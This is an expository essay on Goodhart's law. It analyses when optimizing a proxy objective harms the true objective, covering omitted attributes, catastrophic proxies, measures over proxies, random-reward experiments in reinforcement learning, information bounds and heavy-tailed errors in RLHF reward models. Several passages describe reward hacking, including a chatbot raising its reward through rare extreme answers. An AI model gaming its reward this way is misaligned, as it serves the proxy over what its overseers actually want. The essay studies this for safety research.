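Suppose V is x + y and the proxy U is x, and that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds. The best state by V has x = y = 3.32, so V is about 6.64. Maximizing U leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, where V is 4.25. That is an increase from 4 if the world started at (2, 2), but a decrease from 6 if it started at (3, 3). Whether maximizing U counts as a modest success or a failure therefore depends on the starting state.

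The minimum value of y matters a great deal here. If y could go down to −10, the optimizer would lower it by ten units to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and V would end at about −5.7. With a minimum of −100, V would end at about −95.7. So V falls without limit only across worlds with lower and lower minimums for y.

Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because it can hold in worlds where optimizing the proxy does no harm compared with the starting point, and too strong, because it excludes any V with a floor, meaning a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we squeeze V into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of any states. The optimizer behaves exactly as before, and the state it reaches is still worse than (3, 3). But every feasible state now has V of at least 0, even those with y at minus a billion, since the definition ignores the lower bounds on attributes. The set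 of feasible states with V ≥ 0 is therefore unbounded and not compact. Relabeling the values can make the condition fail while the harm remains, so the condition does not capture what goes wrong.

He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute be above its minimum in every state that maximizes V, so the state that maximizes U does not maximize V. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute be above its minimum in the starting state, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Maximizing U then leads to a state worse than the starting one. Both conditions still hold when V is squeezed, because they depend only on how V ranks states.

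In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2). Minimal Balance corresponds to judging failure against the best available state, and Actual Balance to judging it against the status quo. Neth also measures the loss by each standard. Optimizing the proxy leads to an outcome about 2.4 worse than the best available state from either start. That outcome is 1.75 worse than the status quo at (3, 3) and 0.25 better than the status quo at (2, 2).

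Actual Balance is a better condition, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted attributes end at their minimum, and Actual Balance is the premise that reaching such a minimum is worse than the present. We still have to decide whether that premise holds for a given proxy and a given world. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat balanced. He suggests that if a university department maximized the number of papers it published, no quantity would make up for the papers having no significance at all. That is convincing for this proxy, but it would be less so for one that left out only something minor.

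The result has two other limits. First, it describes only the end of optimization, and Neth stresses that it gives no information about how soon the harm arrives. From (2, 2), for example, an optimizer might first use up the spare resources by raising x to 4, which takes V to 6, and only then start cutting y. Stopping before it cut y would have given an excellent result. Second, leaving attributes out of the proxy is dangerous only when the optimizer can trade them away. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimizer must hold the omitted attributes constant, and U values the included attributes as V does at those fixed levels, then every gain in U is an equal gain in V.

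### Worlds that contain a catastrophic proxy

Even a proxy that leaves nothing out can go badly wrong. Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy has to be before we can rule out a full catastrophe, with V at its lowest possible level. In their simplest model there is a finite number of states, and testers can make sure that U differs from V in at most a fraction β of them. Suppose that no state is perfect, so V is below 1 everywhere, and that V is not the same everywhere. Their Theorem 4.1 is then:

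There is a catastrophic U that passes the test if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

A proxy can fail under strong optimization because it misjudges a single state. The proof builds such a proxy by copying V and changing the worst state's score to 1. Every other state scores less than 1, so the optimizer picks the worst one. With a million states, this proxy passes a test that allows a single error, and a stricter test would allow no errors.

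Perfect states give some protection, because they already have the highest score and would tie with the misjudged state. U is catastrophic only if it misjudges all of them as well. If V takes at least three different values and 1,000 states are perfect, that takes at least 1,001 errors (Theorem 4.2). So the outlook is better if people would be entirely content with many different worlds.

Even this protection disappears in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues model the world as a set of quantities that each vary between 0 and 1, and they let testers require that U be within α of V except in a region with probability less than β. Theorem 5.1 shows that for every continuous V that reaches both 0 and 1, some catastrophic U passes this test, however small α and β are. The construction adds a thin spike to the graph of V at a point where V is 0, so that U rises to 1 there. Elsewhere U stays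 close to V, but the construction trims the highest values slightly so that U reaches 1 only at the spike. It also trims the lowest values and adds a downward spike so that U still covers the full range from 0 to 1. The spikes can be made thin enough to satisfy any β.

A thin spike is hard for both testers and weak optimizers to find. If the spike takes up one billionth of the world, testers who compare U with V at a million random points miss it 99.9% of the time. An optimizer that picks at random from the top 0.1% of outcomes has at most a one-in-a-million chance of landing in it. The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited optimization, where the optimizer is sure to end up in the spike, so it applies to extreme outcomes and implies little about most high-scoring ones.

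Cross and colleagues also consider tradeoff proxies, which include every attribute people care about but weigh them differently. They assume that the attributes cannot grow without limit. A state is on the frontier if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Optimizing any tradeoff proxy leads to the frontier, and each point on the frontier can be reached by optimizing some tradeoff proxy. Some tradeoff proxy therefore takes V to η or lower exactly when some state on the frontier has a V of η or lower (Theorem 6.1). In their example, a restaurant cares about both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. Optimizing some proxy that gives weight to both will still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

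We can apply this to Neth's example, with its limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The frontier runs from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and the lowest V on it is 4.25, at the two ends. So a proxy that includes both x and y can do as badly as one that ignores y, but no worse. To do that badly, it has to get the weights very wrong:

| Proxy U | Final state (x, y) | V | Loss compared with the best state |
|---|---|---|---|
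| x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2x + y | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 5x + y | (4.06, 1.74) | 5.80 | 0.85 |
| 19x + y | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 |

A proxy that overrates x by a factor of two loses less than 3% of the attainable value. No tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state overall, (0, 0), because that state is not on the frontier. Full catastrophes require a set of possible states in which one state is on the frontier but no better than any other state in any respect. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but not very natural.

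They also say that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that such proxies are likely. They call the spike construction unnatural and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require probabilities for the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

Their example of the two trains shows that catastrophic proxies can exist and still be rare. It has four states, so by Theorem 4.1 a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as the proxy may be wrong about one of them. If one state, chosen at random, gets a random score between 0 and 1, a catastrophe occurs only when that state is the crash (probability 1/4) and its score is above the best state's 0.9 (probability 1/10). The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 1/4 × 1/10 = 2.5%.

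| Top outcome for U | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 75% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 20% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 2.5% |

The outcome U ranks highest is still the best one in three quarters of cases, and its average value is 0.825. When it isn't the best, U has usually underrated the best state, so the optimizer picks the next best.

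Cross and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches, so the accuracy needed to rule out a catastrophic proxy soon becomes unattainable. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and one error among them can be enough to cause a catastrophe. But if there is still only one crash state and the best state is still worth 0.9, a single random error causes the catastrophe in only about 0.01% of cases, down from 2.5% in the smaller junction.

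But a larger junction would probably have more errors and more ways to crash. If a quarter of the 1,024 scores were random, at least one of them would almost certainly be above 0.9, and the top outcome would in effect be a state drawn at random. If half of the settings led to a crash, optimizing about half of these proxies would cause one. The condition in Theorem 4.1 would be the same whether one setting in 1,024 or half of them led to a crash.

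## What "most proxies" means once proxies are given probabilities

We could calculate percentages in the junction example only because it included a rule for how errors arise. Counting the proxies usually can't replace such a rule, because there are nearly always infinitely many of them.

### Why counting doesn't work

Suppose a restaurant can run its kitchen carefully or in a hurry. The careful kitchen earns 8 points for customer satisfaction and serves 3 hundred meals a week. The hurried kitchen earns 2 points and serves 6 hundred. V is satisfaction plus hundreds of meals, so the careful kitchen is worth 11 and the hurried one 8. The owner isn't sure how to weigh the two and uses a proxy,

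U = satisfaction + r × meals,

with some r between 0.1 and 10. If r is above 2, the hurried kitchen scores higher and the proxy fails.

There are infinitely many values of r on each side of 2. Rescaling the range from 2 to 10 to fit the range from 0.1 to 2 pairs each failing proxy with exactly one sound one, so the two groups are the same size. Neither group is generic either, since each contains a whole interval.

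To get a share, we need a measure, which assigns a weight to each range of r. The obvious choice is to spread the weight evenly between 0.1 and 10. The failing range is then 8 units long out of 9.9, so 81% of proxies fail. But the owner could have written the proxy as

U = s × satisfaction + meals,

where s is 1/r and also runs from 0.1 to 10. This is the same set of proxies, because multiplying a proxy by a constant doesn't change which kitchen it ranks first. The proxy now fails when s is below 0.5. If we spread the weight evenly over s, only 4% of proxies fail.

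Both measures in some sense treat every exchange rate between meals and satisfaction alike, yet they give opposite answers to whether most proxies fail. A compromise that gives equal weight to equal ratios (so r between 1 and 2 counts as much as r between 2 and 4) puts the share at 35%.

Computers store only finitely many values of r, so in practice we could count them. About 34% of the stored values between 0.1 and 10 are above 2, because the standard format packs numbers more densely near zero. That share depends on how computers store numbers, not on anything about restaurants. Counting computer programs has a similar problem, because we can list them all, but the share of failures then depends on the order of the list. If failing and sound proxies alternate, half of them fail. If we rearrange the same infinite list so that nine sound proxies follow each failing one, the share drops to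 10%.

### If one knows only that U and V differ

Someone who has no idea which measure is right might choose one that favors no direction of error. Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows the proxy U but not the difference W = V − U, and that considers W exactly as likely as −W. The possible errors then cancel out on average, so the agent's best estimate of V is U, and it maximizes U without restraint.

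This measure also implies that maximizing U does harm with probability at most one half. Maximizing U is worse than some default policy only if W favors the default by more than U favors the top policy. Whenever this holds for W, the equally likely error −W favors the top policy, and under −W maximizing U does no harm. Someone with a symmetric measure therefore can't also believe that most proxies fail by the baseline standard.

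Armstrong replies that people don't really hold a symmetric measure. In his example, a factory wants nails, and the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. A powerful optimizer would turn the world's metal into straight pieces, and the number of real nails would collapse. The mirror-image error gives a true objective of twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Maximizing the proxy would serve that objective very well, but nobody has that objective. If the agent knows that maximizing the proxy would be worse than the default, it can discard every error W for which that is false. The average of the remaining W is no longer zero, so the agent maximizes something other than U.

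How much this helps depends on how the errors are related. A commenter on the post objects that if W can be any function at all, learning about the top policy gives the agent almost no information about other policies. Suppose the default is worth 0, option A scores 10 on the proxy and option B scores 9.9. Each option's true value is its score plus an error of +20 or −20, with equal probability and independent of the other's error. If the agent learns that maximizing U would do harm, it knows that A is worth −10 and switches to B, which is still as likely to do harm as good. If A and B were nearly the same plan and shared an error, ruling out A would rule out B as well.

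Armstrong fixes the proxy and varies the true objective V, which suits an agent that doesn't know what people want. The claim that most proxies fail fixes V and varies the proxy, and the limit of one half no longer applies. For example, if people already have the best available option, optimizing any proxy that ranks another option first does harm.

### A measured share: random rewards

Few studies estimate the share of proxies that fail under strong optimization. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, did so by randomly generating small artificial worlds and proxies. Some worlds were square grids in which an agent walked to a goal, sometimes beside a cliff it could slip over. Others had random transitions between states, and the rest were branching trees. The researchers varied the size of the worlds, the weight the agent gave to later rewards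 and the number of states with no reward.

In each world they drew two reward functions at random from the same distribution. One served as the true objective V and the other, R, supplied the error. The proxies were mixtures of the two,

U = (1 − t) V + t R,

with ten proxies per run, ranging from close copies of V to functions nearly unrelated to it. The researchers then trained an agent on each proxy at many levels of optimization strength, from almost random behavior up to the best policy for U, and recorded V at each level.

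They counted a failure whenever V at full strength was lower than the highest V at any weaker level. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The paper's introduction says the effect occurs "with high probability", a section heading calls it "pervasive", and the results section more mildly calls it "common (albeit not universal)". The experiment supports "pervasive" in the sense that the effect turns up in many kinds of world, but it contradicts the claim that most proxies fail, since about four in five did not.

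The 19.3% is an average over a particular collection of worlds, and the makeup of that collection determines how much each kind of world counts. Worlds with random transitions supply about a third of the data because the researchers tried more versions of them. The average also depends on how the mixtures are spaced. Drops were larger for proxies further from V, so a collection with fewer close copies of V would probably have had more failures.

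This standard of failure differs from the four in the million-option example because it compares the end of optimization with the best point along the way. A tiny dip in V counts as a failure even if the final policy is far better than the starting one, while a proxy that raises V to a mediocre level and leaves it there counts as a success. Most drops seem to have been small. In follow-up experiments, mostly in worlds with random transitions, the average drop (including runs with no drop) ranged from under 1% to about 3% of the gap between the worst and the best policy. V also peaked later in these experiments when the proxy was closer to V, so close proxies can look sound for longer during optimization.

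### Why V turns around

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops with the geometry behind the theorem on hackable pairs, in which policies are points and reward functions are directions. Together the policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, such as a cube.

Suppose an optimizer starts inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. At first it moves straight along U, which also raises V if the angle between U and V is less than 90 degrees. When it hits a face, it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises U, and this may lower V.

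In a two-dimensional example with a horizontal ceiling, U points up and leans 20 degrees to the right, so the optimizer slides right after hitting the ceiling. If V is 10 degrees to the left of U, it still leans 10 degrees to the right, and the slide raises V. If V is 30 degrees to the left of U, it leans 10 degrees to the left, and the slide lowers V. V can start to fall at a face only if its angle to U is larger than the angle between U and the line perpendicular to the face, which is 20 degrees here.

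The harm depends on how long the optimizer slides. With the 30-degree proxy, if the optimizer travels 1 unit before it reaches the ceiling, V rises by 0.87. Each unit of sliding then lowers V by 0.17. After 3 units V is 0.35 above its starting value, but after 6 units it is 0.18 below it. The proxy counts as a failure in both cases if we compare V with its peak, but only after 6 units if we compare V with its starting value.

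In a world with many states the optimizer hits one face after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rate at which U rises per unit of distance never increases along this path. The critical angle therefore shrinks from face to face, so a proxy that passes the first few faces safely may fail at a later one. In this setting, that is a concrete mechanism for the claim about extreme outcomes. It also explains why most of the proxies did not fail, since a proxy whose angle to V is smaller than every critical angle on the path never lowers V.

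The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose we know that the angle between U and V is at most θ. Then the next step could lower V exactly when U rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. In the flat picture, U rises along the ceiling at sin 20° = 0.34 times its fastest rate. If θ is 10 degrees, the limit is 0.17 and the optimizer may continue. If θ is 30 degrees, the limit is 0.5 and it must stop at the ceiling.

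The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost on average about 10% of the true reward in worlds with random transitions and 44% in the cliff worlds, although in some runs it gained reward. These losses occur because the rule stops the optimizer as soon as any V that the angle allows is about to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The rule also needs a reliable value for θ, because the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger.

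### How much information a safe proxy needs

A different approach avoids choosing a measure over proxies and assigns probabilities to what people want and to how the world works. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy has to reveal about V before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They limit the question to consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected U. Under some further assumptions, if the agent achieves an average V of at least V†, then

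I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q).

I(V; U) is the mutual information between V and U, the number of bits of information the proxy carries about V. The designer has to communicate at least this many bits, whether through code, written instructions or examples. If the designer can only ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes, each choice conveys at most one bit.

V† is the safety threshold, and the paper counts any average performance below it as catastrophic. V itself can range from −1 to 1. The threshold lies somewhere between q and the baseline, which in this paper is the best average value that a policy can achieve without any information about V or the world. (For a robot, such a policy would mostly consist of falling over.)

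The quantity q is the average V of the outcome when a capable agent maximizes an objective that contains no information about V, plus half the standard deviation of V. Marklund and colleagues argue that q is close to zero in the cases that worry them, because competently pursuing an arbitrary goal leads to a world that people would find nearly worthless.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between two biased coins that succeed with probabilities a and b:

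D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The rarer good outcomes are by default, the larger D gets.

Finally, p is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. Exact outcomes, such as a particular sequence of everything a program will ever be asked to do, have very low attainability.

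A simplified version shows why p matters so much. Suppose every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0), and only 1% are safe. The outcomes fall into a million equally likely groups. The agent will be able to reach the outcomes of only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The designer therefore needs a proxy whose top-scoring outcome in each group is likely to be safe, and has to arrange this separately for each of the million groups.

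If the threshold V† is 0.5, then D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) is about 2.33 bits per group. A million groups need about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. If people supplied these bits through paired choices, it would take at least 2.3 million of them, which is a lot of work but not an absurd amount. The picture changes with other inputs (the threshold is 0.5 throughout):

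| Attainability p | Minimum information if q = 0.01 | Minimum information if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Dividing p by a thousand multiplies the minimum by a thousand, while dividing q by ten thousand only about quadruples it. Whether the bound is prohibitive therefore depends mostly on how attainable the outcomes are, which the paper does not measure.

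The authors illustrate the scale with a coding agent at a company. A full record of everything the agent will observe might take terabytes, and a proxy might need a contingency plan with millions or billions of such records. But the bound depends on the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits, however long the record is. For the D factor alone to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

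Good outcomes might really be that rare, since nearly all conceivable records of that length are meaningless noise. But then a short rule such as "no noise" would exclude almost all bad outcomes. The theorem rules out such shortcuts because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one record is excellent gives no information about another that differs by a single comma. It also assumes that what people value is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independence between outcomes is a limitation.

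Their Theorem 2 partly relaxes it. The theorem sorts outcomes into known cells, with V the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. A cell can be much easier to reach than any single outcome in it, which shrinks the bound. The authors expect this to make little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a deterministic world, a cell is no easier to reach than its members if they are all attainable or all unattainable.

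The minimum depends heavily on the "all or none" assumption. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. Real cells presumably lie between these two cases, and where they lie determines whether there is a serious obstacle or none.

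In the introduction and conclusion, Marklund and colleagues describe their result as giving conditions under which "virtually any consequentialist objective" leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. The theorem concerns an average over V, the world and the proxy, and most proxies can be above the threshold even when the average is below it. If 70% of proxies lead to a value of 0.6 and the other 30% to −1, the average is only 0.12. In the simplified version with safe and unsafe outcomes, the result is also a claim about most cases, because the average value is the probability of a safe outcome. In that version, a proxy with fewer than 2.3 million bits about V leads to a safe outcome less than half the time, and one with a tenth of that does so at most about 11% of the time.

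The proxy also needs so many bits because it is fixed before anyone knows what is attainable. If the designer could wait until the agent had found out which of the million groups it can reach, the proxy would need a good top outcome in only that group, and the minimum would drop from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The paper therefore suggests that agents keep learning what people want while they operate.

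The other remedy they discuss is to limit the agent. Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, replaces the agent that maximizes U outright with one that pays a penalty for moving away from a default mix of policies, measured by the same distance between distributions as in the first section. It states:

For any K above zero, there is a proxy that carries at most K bits of information about V and with which the agent does better than the baseline at some level of optimization above zero.

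The only condition is that the default policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of V plus random noise. Such a proxy is right slightly more often than wrong, so optimizing U a little improves V on average. Optimizing it harder can lead to outcomes where the noise dominates. The theorem shows only that some proxy and some level of optimization work. The gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't include a method for finding the right level.

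### Which proxies to count

A measure over proxies can represent at least three things: arbitrary draws, the proxies that fit the available evidence, or the proxies that a particular training process would produce. Evidence can narrow the disagreement between measures without removing it. In the restaurant example, suppose the owner watches customers for a month and concludes that r is between 0.5 and 2.5. An even spread over r now gives a failure rate of 25%, down from 81%, and an even spread over s gives 6%, up from 4%. If the observations had shown that r is below 2, both rates would be zero.

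Evidence narrows the disagreement only if it bears on the outcomes an optimizer would choose. In the example of a million options with values from 0 to 0.9, suppose testers have checked 1,000 and found that U equals V on each. If all the remaining scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the top-scoring option is almost certainly untested, and its value is below 0.8 about 89% of the time. If instead U equals V everywhere except on one untested option, which has a random score, the top option's value is below 0.8 only about 9% of the time. Both kinds of proxy fit the test perfectly. Nearly all the functions that fit the test are of the first kind, but no sensible training process would fill in 999,000 scores at random.

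Karwowski and colleagues mention earlier work in which Pan and colleagues constructed proxies by hand for several environments and found that most led to reward hacking. The 19.3% for random mixtures does not contradict this, because the two results are fractions of different sets of proxies.

The relevant proxies for predicting what an AI system will do are those its training could have produced. In principle, we can sample them by repeating the training with different data and different random starting points, and then count how many fail. This is expensive for large systems, and testing whether a proxy fails under much stronger optimization than anyone has yet applied would require applying that optimization. A theoretical shortcut would be to predict the distribution of proxies from some general property of training.

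Cross and colleagues consider one such property, simplicity. There is evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, which is a reason to use a simplicity prior. This prior gives each function a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. As with the Minecraft city, the result depends on the programming language, or in theoretical terms on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Cross and colleagues point out that, by choosing the machine, one can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

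Suppose that in one language a faithful copy of V takes 1,000 bits and a catastrophic proxy takes 1,020, because the program has to describe the extra spike. The faithful copy is then about a million times as likely. Another language might have a built-in 10-bit command for the catastrophic proxy, which would make that proxy far more likely than the faithful copy. The second language is contrived, but simplicity alone doesn't rule it out. As Cross and colleagues say, getting a probability of catastrophe would require a stronger assumption about which language corresponds to a given training process. The mathematics of the prior can't settle that, because it depends on how training works.

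Designers also discard proxies whose faults they notice, so the proxies in use are a filtered sample of those that training produces. Marklund and colleagues accept that one can usually patch a reward function to exclude a particular failure once someone finds it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Filtering also removes mainly the proxies that fail early. Suppose that out of 100 proxies, 10 fail in a search through 1,000 options, another 20 fail only in a search through a million, and 70 never fail. Testers who search through 1,000 options discard the first 10. Of the 90 they approve, 20 still fail in the larger search, so the failure rate there falls only from 30% to 22%, even though every approved proxy passed the test.

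## Regressional failure and the typical high-scoring outcome

Testers can discard a proxy once they notice its faults, but almost every measurement also contains random errors that they can't spot in this way. Examiners, for example, mark some students a little generously and others a little harshly. If a college gives a prize for the highest mark, the winner is probably both able and lucky in the marking. Selecting for luck along with ability is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. It can happen with a single proxy, so "most" here refers to most of the outcomes that score highly on that proxy.

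### Selecting for error

Suppose that

U = V + X,

where X is the error, the amount by which the proxy overrates an outcome (negative if it underrates it). For now, let X be independent of V, so that good and bad outcomes have the same chance of any given error. A high V and a high X both raise U, so an optimizer that selects for high U selects for both.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the resulting disappointment its name. The paper is about analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and trusts its estimate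 overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54.

*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) concludes that optimizing a measure of success, "however weakly", makes people more likely to miss their target. That is true if the target is the estimate itself. But selecting on a noisy score can work very well if the aim is to find a good option.

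### Two bell curves

Let V and X both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average option is then worth 0. V and X have the same distribution, so when we know only their sum, each must account for half of it on average:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

If their variances differ, we can split V into a equal independent pieces and X into b pieces of the same size, where a and b are proportional to the variances. Each piece accounts for an equal share of u, so

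E[V | U = u] = u × a/(a + b).

Suppose an optimizer draws 10,000 options and keeps the one with the highest score. U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 5.45. Because the variances are equal, the value of that option is about half its score, or 2.72. That is better than 99.7% of all options, though the most valuable of the 10,000 has a value of about 3.85.

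Among options that score 5.45, V follows a bell curve with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Such an option has a 99.994% chance of being worth less than its score and about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being worse than the average option. Allowing for variation in the top score from search to search raises the second figure to about 1 in 10,000. A new set of errors is in effect a new proxy, so about one proxy in 10,000 of this kind has a top option that is worse than average.

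The same pattern holds for whole groups of high scorers. With equal variances, a fraction f/2 of the options in the top fraction f are worse than the average option:

| Options kept | Worth less than their score | Worse than the average option |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 95% | 5% |
| Top 1% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Top 0.1% | 99.95% | 0.05% |

Most selected outcomes are worth less than their scores, and stronger selection makes this worse. But almost all of them are still better than the average option, and stronger selection makes failure by that standard even rarer. Even when the error has nine times the variance of V, the best of 10,000 options scores about 12.2, is worth about 1.2, and is worse than average only about one time in ten.

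### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and Thomas (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that on a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A high score is therefore usually the sum of two moderately high parts. In the equal-variance example, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from V = 5 and X = 5 as from V = 0 and X = 10.

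Heavy tails reverse this, as in the case Kwa and Thomas also consider where the probabilities of V and X fall off like e^(−√|x|). A score of 100 is then about 60 times as likely to come from V = 0 and X = 100 as from V = 50 and X = 50. Options that score 100 are still worth 50 on average, by the same symmetry as before, but about half are worth nearly 100 and the other half nearly nothing. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, almost all of the very highest scores come from error.

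A simple example shows how gradual the change can be. Suppose half of all options are worth 10, the other half are worth nothing, and the proxy overrates each by at least 1. The error follows a power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³.

| Lowest score kept | Fraction of options kept | Share worth 10 | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 50% | 5.0 |
| 11 | One in 2 | 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 20 | One in 1,800 | 89% | 8.9 |
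| 30 | One in 12,000 | 77% | 7.7 |
| 100 | One in 840,000 | 58% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 51% | 5.1 |

To score 100 or more, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 100, while an option worth 10 needs an error of at least 90. Errors of at least 90 are only 1.37 times as common as errors of at least 100, so being worth 10 does little to help an option score that high. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, practically every option that scored 20 or more would be worth 10.

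Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average over all options, as the threshold t rises, under these conditions:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

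The second condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. It roughly means that when two errors have a huge sum, it's because one of them is huge. Power laws and log-normal distributions satisfy this condition. The third condition requires V's tail to be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor.

They also prove a result in the other direction. If X and V are independent, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average V of the selected options grows without limit. This covers errors X that follow a bell curve or cannot exceed some fixed size, whatever the tail of V.

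### Why independent error cannot make selection harmful

The average V never falls below its starting level in the table. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), a technical appendix to Kwa and Thomas's post, proves this for any error independent of V. If we fix the error at x, an option scores at least t exactly when V is at least t − x. Keeping only those options removes the lowest values of V, which cannot lower the average. This holds for every x, so it holds across all errors.

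The same argument applies to the share of bad outcomes. If the error is independent of V, then for any value b, the share of options worth less than b is no higher among those scoring above a threshold than among all options. So most high-scoring outcomes can be bad only if most outcomes were bad before selection.

When Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic", they mean that strong optimization is no better than not optimizing. How bad that is depends on the starting distribution. If the options are a company's usual plans, a return to the average wastes only the effort of searching. Kwa and Thomas consider searching random strings of 10,000 bits for AI safety research, using human ratings as the proxy. The average random string is worthless, so a return to the average means finding nothing.

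Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence described in the first section. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward has a heavy tail, a chatbot can raise its average reward without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the original.

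The proof makes a few extreme answers more common. Suppose the original chatbot's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If the new chatbot gives answers with a reward above 10,000 one time in 1,000, its average reward rises from 1.5 to about 16.5, but its distance from the original is only about 0.03 bits. The other 999 answers are like the original's, so V hardly changes if the extreme rewards come from error. The proof shows that such a chatbot is possible, but not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would move far from the original chatbot, which might let V rise.

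Kwa and colleagues also tested whether two open-source reward models have heavy-tailed rewards. The rewards for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve, while those for 30,000 strings of random text were ambiguous for one of the models. A search for strings with very high rewards found only modest gains. Using the best of these strings one time in 100 would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a distance of more than 13 nats, or about 19 bits. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it couldn't rule out rare extreme rewards. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, optimization should keep increasing V. But Gao and colleagues had found that V falls when training pushes too hard on small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on V.

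### Errors that depend on V

A proxy can be right on average about every kind of option and still lead an optimizer to one of the worst. Suppose 99% of options are worth between 0 and 1, and the proxy's error for each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The other 1% are worth −100. The proxy's score is 10 too low for 99% of these and 990 too high for the rest, so its average error for them is also zero. One option in 10,000 is therefore worth −100 but scores 890, while no option worth between 0 and 1 scores above 2. The highest-scoring of 100 random options is worth −100 about 1% of the time, the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 63%, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost always.

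In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that average V can fall without limit as selection gets stronger. In their construction, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of V, but its tail gets heavier as V gets worse.

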